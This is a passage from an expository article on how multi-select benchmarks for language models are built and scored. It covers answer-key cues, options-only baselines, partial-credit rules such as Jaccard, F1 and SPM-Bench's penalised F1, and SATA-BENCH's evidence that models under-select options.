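**Grouping true and false claims.** For *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 21,525 statements from 62 textbooks and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a similar number of false ones. A program then samples 8 to 10 statements for each question. The statements in a question are mostly independent, because each has to make sense on its own and random sampling rarely picks two that depend on each other. But a false statement would contradict the true one DeepSeek-R1 made it from, so the program should keep the two out of the same question.

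Cues are a bigger worry in this design because textbook authors wrote the true statements and a language model wrote the false ones, so a difference in style could reveal the answer. Testing a model without the question wouldn't detect this, since the question is just "which of these are correct?" and the statements contain everything the model needs. A designer would have to train a classifier to check whether style alone separates the true statements from the false ones, or have the same language model rewrite the true ones.

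A question's key is correct only if the labels on all its statements are correct, and human annotators checked those labels for format but not for accuracy. If 2% of statements had the wrong label, about 17% of nine-statement questions would have at least one error in the key.

*Encyclo-K* also loses most of the protection against guessing because it offers 4 to 8 ready-made combinations of statements, so a random choice is right at least one time in eight. A model that had to choose its own set from nine statements would have 511 possible answers. *SuperGPQA* includes instructions for writing similar questions, with options such as "I and II".

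Designers can also get true and false claims by splitting up a single-answer question, but its wrong options may not be false, because the question writer only needed them to be worse than the best answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes an experiment in which each option became a separate yes-or-no question, using only questions that the model had answered correctly regardless of option order. Models accepted the correct option 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and often accepted wrong options too. This is a good reason to test options separately, but some of the apparent mistakes may be fair readings of options that were not written to stand alone.

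**Adding correct options to a single-answer question.** *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) used GPT-4o to create a second correct answer for 3,718 questions from MMLU-Pro. One question asks what number multiplied by 4 equals 36. Its ten original options are different numbers, including 9, and the new correct option is "36/4". A model that has worked out 9 only has to simplify a fraction to find the second correct answer.

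Suppose a single-answer question offers ten different numbers, of which 9 is correct. Adding 36/4 as a second correct option and making the question multi-select would give almost no protection against guessing. The 11 options form 2,047 non-empty sets, but only one number can be right, so a guesser would have just ten sets to choose from: each of the nine other numbers alone, and {9, 36/4}. Questions written for a single answer often have options that exclude one another, and restating the correct one doesn't change that, so the new option has to be a separate fact.

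*MMLU-Pro+* adds an option that reads "Both X and Y are correct", and the model still picks one letter rather than a set. To stop that option from always being right, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added false "both" options to another 4,153 questions. The "both" option is still correct in 47% of the modified questions, so a model could get nearly half of them right by always choosing it. The researchers checked 100 examples of each type of question by hand, so most of GPT-4o's additions remain unchecked.

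Adding options to a question can introduce several flaws at once. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) audited 12 benchmarks and examined earlier attempts to repair them. The options added in MMLU-Pro, which were meant to be wrong, had lowered scores as intended, but some were implausible and others were correct.

If people have already tagged a collection of texts, the tags can serve as options. These tags are often linked, since a text tagged "infectious disease" is also about disease. A tag's words may also appear in the text, so a model can find some correct options by matching words. The answer key may be incomplete too. If an annotator recorded only an article's main topics, a random draw of "wrong" options can include other topics that apply. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by having three people review the final questions and dropping any that the reviewers disagreed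 on.

### Checks before releasing a benchmark

The first check, which needs no model, is to take a sample of questions, write down which options exclude or imply one another, and count the answer sets that remain possible. If a typical five-option question has 8 possible keys instead of 32, the designer should publish a chance rate of about 1 in 8 rather than 1 in 32. The number of correct options should also vary, and it shouldn't depend on how many options are listed, so that a guesser can't predict it.

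Next, the designer runs an options-only baseline by hiding the question, asking several models for a set, and comparing their exact-match scores with the best blind strategy. Scoring each option separately also helps, because a cue that gives away two of five options may barely affect the exact-match score but still makes the rest of the question easier to guess. If there are enough questions, the designer should also train a small model on the options, because prompting alone missed so much on MMLU-Pro.

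Models that score well from the options alone may have inferred the question rather than used a shortcut. BenchMarker, a toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, has three models answer from the options and then guess the missing question. It flags a shortcut if the models answer correctly but their guess doesn't match the real question. GPT-5's judgments of whether the two matched agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

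*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses a related control that pairs each question with the options from a different one. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance accuracy. On a multi-select benchmark, if a model still often selected the options' original key, it would be getting its answer from the options.

Changing the list of options can show whether a model judges each option separately. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) shuffles, removes and replaces the options of single-answer questions, producing 26 variations of a five-option question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when only the questions it got right in every variation were counted. A designer could delete one option at a time from a multi-select question. If the options are independent,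 the model's judgments of the others should stay the same.

Questions on which every listed statement is wrong also help. Raman and colleagues put a version of "none of the above" in place of the correct answer in some questions and in place of a wrong answer in the rest, which reduced the advantage models got from seeing the options. On a multi-select benchmark, such questions also stop a model from accepting the last option just because it has rejected all the others.

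A question can pass all of these checks and still reward a model that reasons incorrectly. Suppose a question asks which of these animals are mammals: dolphins, bats, kangaroos, penguins and crocodiles. A model that believes mammals are the animals that don't lay eggs would select exactly the right set, because only the penguins and crocodiles lay eggs. Its rule would fail on the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs.

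There is some evidence that judging every option correctly is different from being able to solve the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tested a model on maths questions by having it judge each option separately, with credit only if every judgement was right. The model scored about 50%, close to the 52% it got when it had to produce the answers itself, but the two methods often gave different results on the same question. Agreement between judging every option correctly and producing a correct answer was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

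In mathematics, a question designer can also require proofs. *Sage* (2026), which covers translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check, includes a template for "select all that apply" questions. The model must give the exact list of true statements and a formal proof of each, so a lucky guess gets no credit without the proofs. Few other subjects have an automatic way to check the reasoning behind an answer.

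## Partial credit and per-option scoring compared with exact set match

A model that answers "dolphin, bat" to the mammal question misjudges one of the five options and scores zero under exact set match. The other rules in this section would give the same answer between 0.48 and 0.8 of a point. All the rules give 1 point for the complete answer {A, C, D}, so they differ only in how they score imperfect answers.

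### The rival rules

Four numbers are enough to calculate any of the scores. A question has n options, k of them correct, and the model selects c correct options and w wrong ones. The number of errors, e, is the number of correct options the model leaves out plus the number of wrong ones it selects, so e = (k − c) + w.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact set match | 1 if e = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Half-point scoring | 1 if e = 0, 0.5 if e = 1, otherwise 0 |
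| Per-option scoring | (n − e)/n |
| Jaccard index | c/(k + w) |
| F1 | 2c/(k + c + w) |
| Subset credit | c/k if w = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Right minus wrong | (n − 2e)/n, or 0 if that is negative |
| Penalised F1 | 1 if e = 0, otherwise 0.6 × 2c/(k + c + 6w) |

Per-option scoring gives credit for leaving out a wrong option. A model earns a fifth of a point for not selecting the penguin, as much as it earns for selecting the dolphin. The Jaccard index and F1 don't count wrong options that the model leaves out. Subset credit gives a share of the point for an incomplete answer, but nothing if the model selects any wrong option.

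Rössler and colleagues found half-point, per-option and right-minus-wrong scoring in use at German dental schools. German rules forbid negative marks, so a right-minus-wrong score there stops at zero. Haupt and Kanzow (2023), in *The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics*, describe half-point scoring in examinations at Göttingen and note that it is also called the "Vorkauf method". The penalised F1 comes from *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on microscope images that also uses subset credit.

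The next table shows the scores for three imperfect answers to the mammal question. The last column shows the average score of a guesser who tosses a coin for each of the five animals.

| Rule | A, C | A, B, C, D | All five | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Half-point scoring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Per-option scoring | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
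| F1 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Subset credit | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Right minus wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Penalised F1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The rules don't even agree on which of the first two answers is better. Half-point, per-option and right-minus-wrong scoring treat a missing kangaroo and an added penguin as equally bad. Under the Jaccard index and F1, adding the penguin is the smaller mistake, while subset credit and the penalised F1 favour the incomplete answer. (This affects how many options an unsure model should select.)

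Some partial-credit rules guard against guessing only if test-takers are told how many options are correct. For Pick-N questions, Haupt and Kanzow describe a rule that gives a full point for marking all the correct options and half a point for marking at least half of them. The rule needs no penalty for wrong selections because the software stops students from marking more options than the disclosed number. If the number were not disclosed, a student could get full marks on every question by selecting every option.

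Any rule based on recall alone has the same weakness. In *INPRESS*, a survey of 303 respondents' knowledge of invasive pressure monitoring, the average score on one question was 0.82 when it measured only the share of correct options selected, but 0.16 when wrong selections were also penalized.

### What blind answers earn

Of the 32 sets that five coin tosses can produce, one has no errors and five have exactly one, so half-point scoring gives an average of (1 + 5 × 0.5)/32, or about 11%. That is three and a half times the all-or-nothing rate of 3%. Per-option scoring gives 50% because each toss is right half the time.

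For the Jaccard index, the average depends on the size of the key. On the mammal question, a guesser selects 1.5 correct options on average. The denominator k + w is 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average score is

1.5 × (1/4 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/5) ≈ 0.39.

Under subset credit, a guesser scores only if they avoid both wrong animals, which happens a quarter of the time. When that happens, they have picked half of the correct animals on average, so their expected score is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

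Under right-minus-wrong scoring, someone who chooses by coin toss would average zero if scores could be negative. A minimum score of zero raises that average to 0.19, because unlucky guesses no longer produce negative scores that offset the lucky ones.

Blind guessers can sometimes score higher by selecting every option, or none, than by tossing a coin for each. If k of n options are correct, selecting everything earns k/n under both per-option scoring and the Jaccard index, and 2k/(n + k) under F1. On the mammal question, that beats coin tosses under all three rules. If only two of ten options are correct, selecting everything earns 0.2 under per-option scoring, but selecting nothing earns 0.8. The Jaccard index and F1 give zero for an empty answer if the key has at least one option, so they are vulnerable to over-selection instead. On MultiRC, the reading test described earlier, an average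 of 2.58 options out of 5.44 are correct. By those averages, selecting every option would score about 64 on F1a and coin tosses about 49.

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2023), in *FrenchMedMCQA*, published results that show how misleading this can be. Their dataset has 3,105 questions from French pharmacy examinations, each with five options and between one and five correct answers. They fine-tuned five small language models on it and reported two measures. One is exact set match. They call the other a "Hamming score", but their definition is that of the Jaccard index. (The name invites confusion with per-option scoring, since the Hamming distance between two answers is the number of options on which they differ.)

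The best Jaccard result on the 622 test questions was 38.7%, from a biomedical model called BioBERT. The published counts of correct answers make it possible to work out what a program with no knowledge would get by selecting all five options every time:

(321 × 1 + 97 × 2 + 141 × 3 + 56 × 4 + 7 × 5)/(622 × 5) = 38.5%.

By this measure, the best model was 0.2 percentage points better than selecting everything. Under exact set match, selecting everything would be right on only 7 of the 622 questions, and picking one random option each time would be right on about 10%. BioBERT got 16.7%, so it had learned something. BART, a general-purpose model, did best with 18.6%, although its Jaccard score of 35.0% was lower than BioBERT's.

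*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) used the same two measures on a larger set of French medical questions. Every multi-select question has at least two correct options out of five, so selecting all five earns at least 40% on the Jaccard index. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 43.2% on that index but matched the whole key on only 4.9% of questions. A random guess among the 26 sets with two or more options would match it on 3.8%. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 79.7% on the Jaccard index, less than twice the small model's score, and 55.1% on exact set match, about eleven times the small model's score.

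### Partial marks in JEEBench

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) takes its scoring rule directly from an examination. Its benchmark, JEEBench, has 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, 186 of them multi-select. A complete answer earns 1. An incomplete answer with no wrong selections earns 0.25 for each correct option, and any wrong selection reduces the score to zero. If the key is {A, B, D}, the answer "B, D" earns 0.5, while subset credit as defined above would give 0.67.

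This rule gives no credit for over-selection, but it weakens the protection against guessing. The random baseline on the multi-select problems was 0.144, more than double the 1 in 15 chance of guessing a complete answer to a four-option question. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 0.383, or 0.448 when told to think step by step. A score of 0.383 is ambiguous because a model could get it by answering 38% of the questions completely, or by finding two of the three correct options on 77% of them and never completing one.

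The real examination also has penalties. A complete answer earns 4 marks, each correct option in an incomplete one earns 1, and a wrong selection loses 2. Arora and colleagues described the marking scheme to GPT-4 and let it skip questions. Its total on the single-answer and multi-select questions fell from 308 to 198 marks out of 1,074, and the marks it lost to penalties rose from 181 to 206. Penalties discourage guessing only if the test-taker can tell when it is guessing. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would respond.

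### One set of answers under 41 rules

Comparisons between benchmarks usually mix differences in scoring with differences in questions and test-takers. Kanzow and colleagues avoided this in their dental study by rescoring the same student answers with 40 of the 41 scoring rules they collected from the literature. The remaining rule only works for questions with four options.

| Rule | Mean on multiple true-false questions | Mean on Pick-N questions |
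|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Half-point | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Right minus wrong | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Per-option | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 for a complete answer, −1 for any other | 0.02 | 0.50 |

On the multiple true-false questions, the same 828 answers average 0.51 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.86 under per-option scoring. The university's pass mark is 0.6, so the average answer would fail under the first rule but pass under the second. The full range across the 40 rules was 0.02 to 0.96.

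Half-point scoring differs from all-or-nothing scoring only in giving 0.5 for a single error, so the difference of 0.163 between the unrounded means implies that about 33% of the answers had exactly one error. Only 16% had more, so about two-thirds of the answers that all-or-nothing scoring marked as zero had just one error.

Half-point scoring made almost no difference on the Pick-N questions. Errors on these questions come in pairs, so answers with exactly one error are rare.

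Subtracting chance doesn't make scores from different rules comparable. The usual adjustment is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which sets the expected score from blind guessing to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. If every true-false question had five statements (some had six), the adjusted means would be 0.50 for all-or-nothing, 0.64 for half-point and 0.72 for per-option scoring. The gap between all-or-nothing and per-option scoring shrinks from 35 points to 22, and the rest remains because the rules give different credit for partial knowledge.

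A model's score of 50% on an exact-match benchmark may therefore reflect more knowledge than another model's 70% on a per-option benchmark. The dental study can't show which rule measures knowledge best, because it compares average scores, and a higher average may only mean that a rule gives more credit for the same answers. Finding the best rule would require an independent measure of what the students knew.

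### SPM-Bench's penalised F1

Xiao and colleagues at Alibaba designed the scoring rule for SPM-Bench to give credit for partial understanding without encouraging models to select every option. The benchmark has 2,703 multi-select questions with six options each, based on images from 825 papers in physics and materials science. A typical question shows several microscope images of a surface and asks which statements are consistent with them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and answers, and another model criticised them over several rounds of revision.

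Their objection to exact set match is that it can't distinguish a model that is completely wrong from one that is partly right. They object to ordinary F1 because it gives high scores for careless over-selection. Their alternative, which they call the Strict Imperfection Penalty F1, works as follows:

1. If the selected set matches the key exactly, the score is 1.
2. Otherwise, calculate precision as if each wrong selection were six, so that P = c/(c + 6w). The multiplier of 6 is the parameter Γ.
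3. Calculate recall in the usual way, R = c/k.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R).
5. Multiply the result by 0.6, the parameter λ.

For the mammal answer "A, B, C, D", P is 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3 and R is 1. Their harmonic mean is 0.5, so the score is 0.30. Without the two penalties, the same answer has an F1 of 0.86.

The paper demonstrates the rule with a question whose key is {A, B}.

| Strategy, as the paper names it | Answer | F1 | Subset credit | Penalised F1 |
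|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative | A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Aggressive | A, B, C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gambling | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All wrong | C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary F1 scores the aggressive answer above the conservative one, and the penalised version reverses that order. The paper treats the "gambling" answer as an example of selecting everything, but it contains only four of the six options. Selecting all six would earn 0.50 under ordinary F1 and 0.09 under the penalised version, so ordinary F1 is less vulnerable here than the table suggests.

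Xiao and colleagues say they chose λ = 0.6 and Γ = 6 in a pilot study to ensure that any answer with a wrong option scores below the most cautious partial answer. Checking this with the formula means comparing the most cautious partial answer, which has only one correct option, with the best answer containing an error, which has all the correct options plus one wrong one.

| Correct options | One correct option only | All correct plus one wrong | Γ needed for the cautious answer to win |
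|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | above 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | above 6 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | above 12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | above 20 |

The claim holds for two correct options. With three, the answers tie, as the paper's sensitivity table shows, and with four or five the over-selected answer scores higher. For k correct options, Γ has to be larger than k(k − 1), so no value below 20 works for every key on a six-option question. The paper's four sample questions have between one and three correct options, so the reversal may affect few questions. However, the rule always gives a higher score for leaving out one of several correct options than for adding one wrong one.

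Changing λ can't fix the problem, because λ multiplies the scores of all imperfect answers equally and never changes their order. It only sets how far they fall below a complete answer. At λ = 0, the rule becomes exact set match.

An answer that doesn't match the key can earn at most 0.6, so a model that matches the key on a share M of the questions can't average more than 0.6 + 0.4M. The two highest averages in the paper exceed this limit. One model matched 79.3% of the keys, which allows at most 0.917, but its published penalised F1 is 0.936. The other matched 73.4%, which allows at most 0.894, but its published score is 0.908. Either those scores come from a different formula or the results contain an error, so the penalised averages need checking before anyone relies on them.

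The researchers also take a large gap between subset credit and penalised F1 as a sign that a model selects too many options. They ignore which score is higher, which can reverse the diagnosis. An answer with a wrong selection earns nothing under subset credit but usually earns something under penalised F1, so over-selection raises the penalised score above subset credit. The model they label "Gambling" shows the opposite pattern, with 0.692 for subset credit and 0.646 for penalised F1. It matched the key exactly on 43.2% of questions, so the other 0.26 of its subset credit must come from answers that were incomplete but had no wrong selections. Since each of those earns less than a full point, the model must have given such cautious answers on more than a quarter of the questions.

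Even with its penalties, this rule protects less against guessing than exact set match. On a six-option question with two correct answers, selecting each option by coin toss would earn an average score of about 0.11, compared with 0.016 under exact set match.

### The argument over partial credit

Supporters of partial credit can point out that exact set match discards most of the information in an answer. A five-option question requires five judgements, but the score records only whether all five were right. *Dealing with flawed items in examinations*, an article on German medical examinations, argues that grades should take adequate account of partial knowledge. It also describes a practical drawback of partial credit. If a student has already earned 0.75 points on a faulty question, it is unclear how to compensate them.

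Exact set match can also make steady progress look sudden. If a model's judgements of each option are independent and right 60% of the time, it gets 8% of five-option questions completely right. At 70% it gets 17%, at 80% it gets 33%, and at 90% it gets 59%. Raising per-option accuracy from 60% to 70% therefore adds only 9 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 41. Someone who sees only the exact-match scores could miss early learning.

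Mistakes in the answer key also lower scores less under partial credit. With 2% of options mislabelled, as in the earlier example, a model that answers every option correctly would score 98% under per-option scoring but only about 90% on five-option questions under exact set match. This matters for benchmarks like SPM-Bench, where language models wrote the keys and the published quality check consists of ratings by four other language models. Their average ratings for answer correctness ranged from 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5.

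The main objection to partial credit is that it also rewards guesses, and correcting the average for chance has the same limit here as on single-answer questions. Someone who flips a coin for each of five options will judge at least three correctly half the time, so a per-option score of 0.6 on one question is almost no evidence of knowledge.

Easily dismissed wrong options make this worse. In the earlier 15-option example, a model can reject eight wrong options by topic alone. If it tosses a coin for each of the other seven, it averages 77% under per-option scoring, mostly from options that nobody would have selected. Its chance of getting every option right, as exact set match requires, is 1 in 128.

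For some tasks, an incomplete set is useless. If an analyst listing every computer that an attacker controls misses one, the attacker stays inside the network. Exact set match suits that task, but not a search for relevant papers, where finding eight out of ten is a good result. Xiao and colleagues argue that in laboratory science a false discovery does more harm than a missed one, since it can mislead a whole line of research. That is a reason to penalise wrong selections more than omissions, but it doesn't establish how much more, and a multiplier of 6 may be far too high or too low for another subject.

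Exact set match is the better main score for a benchmark that needs protection against lucky guesses. Of the partial-credit rules compared here, only those that subtract marks for errors and allow negative totals come close to its 3% chance rate on five options. Per-option scoring is a useful second figure because it shows how many judgements were right in the answers that exact set match scored as zero. It should appear next to the scores for selecting every option and for selecting none, because a reader of the French pharmacy results could easily have mistaken 38.7% for a sign of knowledge.

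Benchmark authors can also publish the options each model selected on each question, so readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose. Kanzow and colleagues could compare so many rules on old examinations because the software had recorded which options each student marked.

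## Models that select too few or too many options

Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the answer key being {A}, 0.3 to {B} and 0.3 to {B, C}. Its best answer depends on the scoring rule.

Under exact set match, the model should answer {A}, the set most likely to be the key. Per-option scoring instead rewards each correct judgement. The probability of being correct is 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B, which appears in two of the possible keys, and 0.3 for C. Only B is more likely to be correct than not, so the best answer under this scoring is {B}, even though {B} is less likely than {A} to be the whole key.

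Here are the expected scores of five answers under four of the rules from the previous section.

| Answer | Exact set match | Per-option scoring | F1 | Subset credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.40** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | **0.63** | 0.50 | **0.45** |
| B, C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.57 | **0.62** | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 |

*On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020), which covers programs that attach several labels to one item, gives the first two rules in general form. For per-option scoring, it is enough to select every option that is more likely than not to be correct, whether or not the options are linked. For exact set match, the best answer is the most probable set, and finding it generally requires knowing which options tend to be correct together.

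The two rules give the same answer if the options are independent. They also agree whenever one set has more than a 50% chance of being the key, because every option in that set is then more likely right than wrong, and every option outside it is more likely wrong. They can disagree only when a model is quite unsure and its doubts about different options are connected.

In the table, {A, B} has the highest expected F1 even though the model gives it zero probability of being the key. Either A or B must be correct, so naming both always earns some credit. This effect grows with the model's uncertainty. If exactly one of five options is correct and the model gives each the same probability, naming one option earns an average F1 of 0.20 and naming all five earns 0.33. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) proves that a system built to get the whole set right can lose a lot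 when it is scored by F1.

Subset credit has the opposite effect from F1, since one wrong selection reduces the score to zero. Suppose a model is sure that dolphins and bats are mammals and that penguins and crocodiles aren't, but only 60% sure that kangaroos are. If it includes the kangaroo, it has a 60% chance of a full point and otherwise gets nothing. If it leaves the kangaroo out, it gets two-thirds of a point if kangaroos are mammals and a full point if they aren't, which averages 0.8. Including the kangaroo gives a higher expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure, compared with more than 50% under exact set match.

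Exact set match does not inherently favor short or long answers, but a model that maximizes its expected score can still select too few options on average. Suppose a question has ten independent options, and a model assigns a 90% chance of being correct to each of three, 40% to each of another five, and zero to the last two. Selecting only the first three gives it the best chance of an exact match. By these probabilities, however, an average of 3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.7 options are correct, so over many such questions the model would select 1.7 too few per question. A benchmark would record this as under-selection, even though the model is giving the answer most likely to score.

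Models can rarely reason this way because the prompt usually doesn't include the scoring rule. The standard prompt in SATA-BENCH, for example, includes an instruction to select all the correct choices but no mention that a nearly complete answer earns nothing.

### SATA-BENCH

SATA-BENCH has the most detailed published measurements of how many options models select. Xu and colleagues at Amazon built its 1,604 questions from six existing datasets. The reading questions come from MultiRC, and most of the others were converted from labelling tasks and use the randomly drawn wrong options described earlier.

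| Source | Questions | Options | Average number correct | Selected minus correct | Average miscount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 328 | 3–15 | 2.8 | −0.68 | 0.85 |
| Toxic online text | 255 | 8 | 2.6 | −0.05 | 1.28 |
| Reuters news | 248 | 6 | 2.4 | −0.09 | 0.32 |
| Biomedical articles | 260 | 15 | 5.7 | −1.71 | 2.22 |
| EU laws | 311 | 15 | 5.3 | −1.00 | 1.36 |
| Biotechnology news events | 202 | 6 | 2.6 | −0.28 | 1.08 |

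(The last two columns are averages across models. The miscount ignores whether the model selected too many or too few, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.)

The researchers removed questions with vague words such as "several" or "often", questions that were very easy or very hard to read, and near-duplicates. Five crowd workers then judged whether each remaining question was clear. Finally, at least two experienced annotators checked the answer key for each of 1,650 questions, and a third settled disagreements or discarded the question.

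The annotators saw the original key and the answers of four language models, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 3, which the researchers also tested. The instructions told them to solve each question before looking at these answers. If some annotators looked first, their keys may lean slightly towards those models' answers.

Of the 27 models tested, OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, 41.8%. The models date from 2022 to April 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, and the pattern of their errors is more useful.

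| Model | Exact match | Right number of options | Extra options per question | Missing options per question | Right-sized answers that were fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 46.1% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 45.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 89% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.5% | 48.0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 42.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 22.1% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 81% |
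| Crowd workers | 17.9% | 34.1% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 53% |

The third and fourth columns of figures follow from two published averages: the difference between the number of options selected and the number of correct options, and the absolute value of that difference. Both averages depend on how many options a model selects, not which ones, so replacing a correct option with a wrong one changes neither.

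Xu and colleagues conclude that nearly all models select too few options. On average, 25 of the 27 models did so, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3. GPT-4.1 selected only 0.04 too few options on average, but it selected the wrong number on more than half the questions. Its errors nearly canceled out in the average because it was about as likely to select too many options as too few. Llama 3.1 70B showed a clearer tendency to under-select, averaging 1.3 too few options per question. Models also under-selected more as the number of correct options increased, and no model got more than 20% of the questions fully right when more than seven options were correct.

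No model selected the right number of options on more than 48% of questions. An answer can't match the key unless it has the right number of options, so a model's exact match score can't be higher than this count accuracy. When o3 selected the right number of options, they were the right ones about nine times in ten, so its exact match score was close to its count accuracy.

The questions on which o3 selected the right number of options were probably the easier ones, and it may have done so because it had identified the correct options. Its results on those questions therefore don't show that it could score 90% overall if each question stated how many options to select.

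The crowd workers make an interesting comparison with Llama 3.1 70B. Both got 17.9% of the questions fully right, but for different reasons. The workers chose the right number of options more often, and then about half of those answers contained a mistake. About 90% of the options that Llama selected were correct, compared with 61% for the workers, but it usually stopped too soon. Exact match gives the same score to someone who doesn't know the material well and to a model that gives short, mostly accurate answers. (The workers weren't experts, and the researchers drew one worker's answer at random for each question, so this isn't a measure of the best that people can do.)

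Some models also avoided particular letters, which Xu and colleagues call "unselection bias". Gemini 2.5, the least biased model by their measure, found 6.3% fewer of the correct options labelled M than of correct options in general. The main test always listed the options in the same order, so the model may have been avoiding the position rather than the letter. When the researchers shuffled the options in a separate test, Claude 3 Haiku's exact match score fell by 24 percentage points and its precision by about 35. This effect is so large for a change in order that it needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Llama 3.1 405B's precision fell by only about 4 points.

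### Telling the model how many options are correct

If models can identify the correct options but misjudge how many to select, telling them the number should help a lot. Xu and colleagues tested this and several other prompt changes on three models and published the averages.

| Change | Exact match | Precision | Selected minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 33.0% | 84.6% | −0.25 |
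| Number of correct options disclosed | 54.0% | 83.3% | −0.08 |
| Average number across the benchmark disclosed | 27.3% | 76.2% | −0.40 |
| Split into single-answer questions | 45.5% | – | – |
| Examine each option in turn | 30.5% | 86.3% | −0.64 |
| Examine each option, with worked examples | 30.9% | 85.8% | −0.48 |
| Worked examples only | 28.4% | 76.6% | −0.42 |
| Options labelled 1, 2, 3 | 35.5% | 83.0% | −0.37 |

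Telling the models how many options were correct raised exact match by 21 percentage points, by far the largest gain, but they still got 46% of the questions wrong. They had gotten 67% wrong under the standard prompt, so not knowing the number accounts for a little under a third of those errors. The rest must have other causes, such as missing knowledge or mistakes in the answer key.

Even that third is probably an overestimate of the effect of stopping early, because the number of correct options is also a clue. Suppose a model has settled every option except two, each equally likely to be right or wrong. Without the number, it has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both right. With the number, it can work out whether neither, one or both belong in the answer. It then has to guess only when the answer is one, so its chance rises to 3 in 4. A model with no habit of under-selecting would benefit just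 as much.

For the single-answer version, the researchers turned a question with three correct and six wrong options into three questions, each offering one of the correct options and the same six wrong ones. The model got credit only if it answered all three correctly. It had to pick each correct option over the wrong ones, but it didn't have to decide how many options to select. The models got credit for 45.5% of the original questions, 12.5 points more than under the standard prompt. On more than half the questions, they therefore made at least one mistake that wasn't caused by stopping too early.

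When the models were asked to examine each option in turn, they selected even fewer options, and exact match fell slightly. But the published prompt for this experiment begins by telling the model that there are "four candidate answers (A, B, C, and D)" and that it should "choose the best answer". The questions had up to 15 options and always at least two correct ones, so a model that followed this instruction would select too few. The prompts with worked examples begin the same way. These experiments therefore don't show that going through the options one by one is useless.

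The prompt that disclosed the number was also oddly worded. It reused the sentence from the prompt that disclosed the average, "The number of average selected options is", followed by the correct number for that question. The models evidently understood it well enough to improve, but a clearer sentence might have helped more.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models select too few options because developers train and test them mostly on questions with a single correct answer. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

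### Reading a set from a model's probabilities

Six of the seven small open models in SATA-BENCH under-selected more than any of the larger models, perhaps partly because of how the researchers read their answers. For the small models, the researchers counted an option as selected if the model's probability of starting its reply with that option's letter was above a threshold, and ignored what the model wrote. They set the threshold separately for each model, using 100 questions, to get the best Jaccard index rather than the best exact match.

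This method can miss options the model would select. A model about to write "A, C, D" has to start with A, so it may give A nearly all the probability and leave almost nothing for C and D. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) looked at these probabilities at each step of an answer and found that models tend to suppress all but one label at a time. Fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, strengthened this tendency. Larger models concentrated the probability more but ranked the labels better.

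By this method, Qwen2.5-14B selected 2.2 options too few on SATA-BENCH and got 6.3% of the questions fully right. But on *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, the assistant version of the same model selected an average of 3.40 options on questions that had an average of 3.50 correct, with precision and recall both above 90%. The questions and training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, but it is a good reason not to treat the SATA-BENCH result as a fixed trait of the model.

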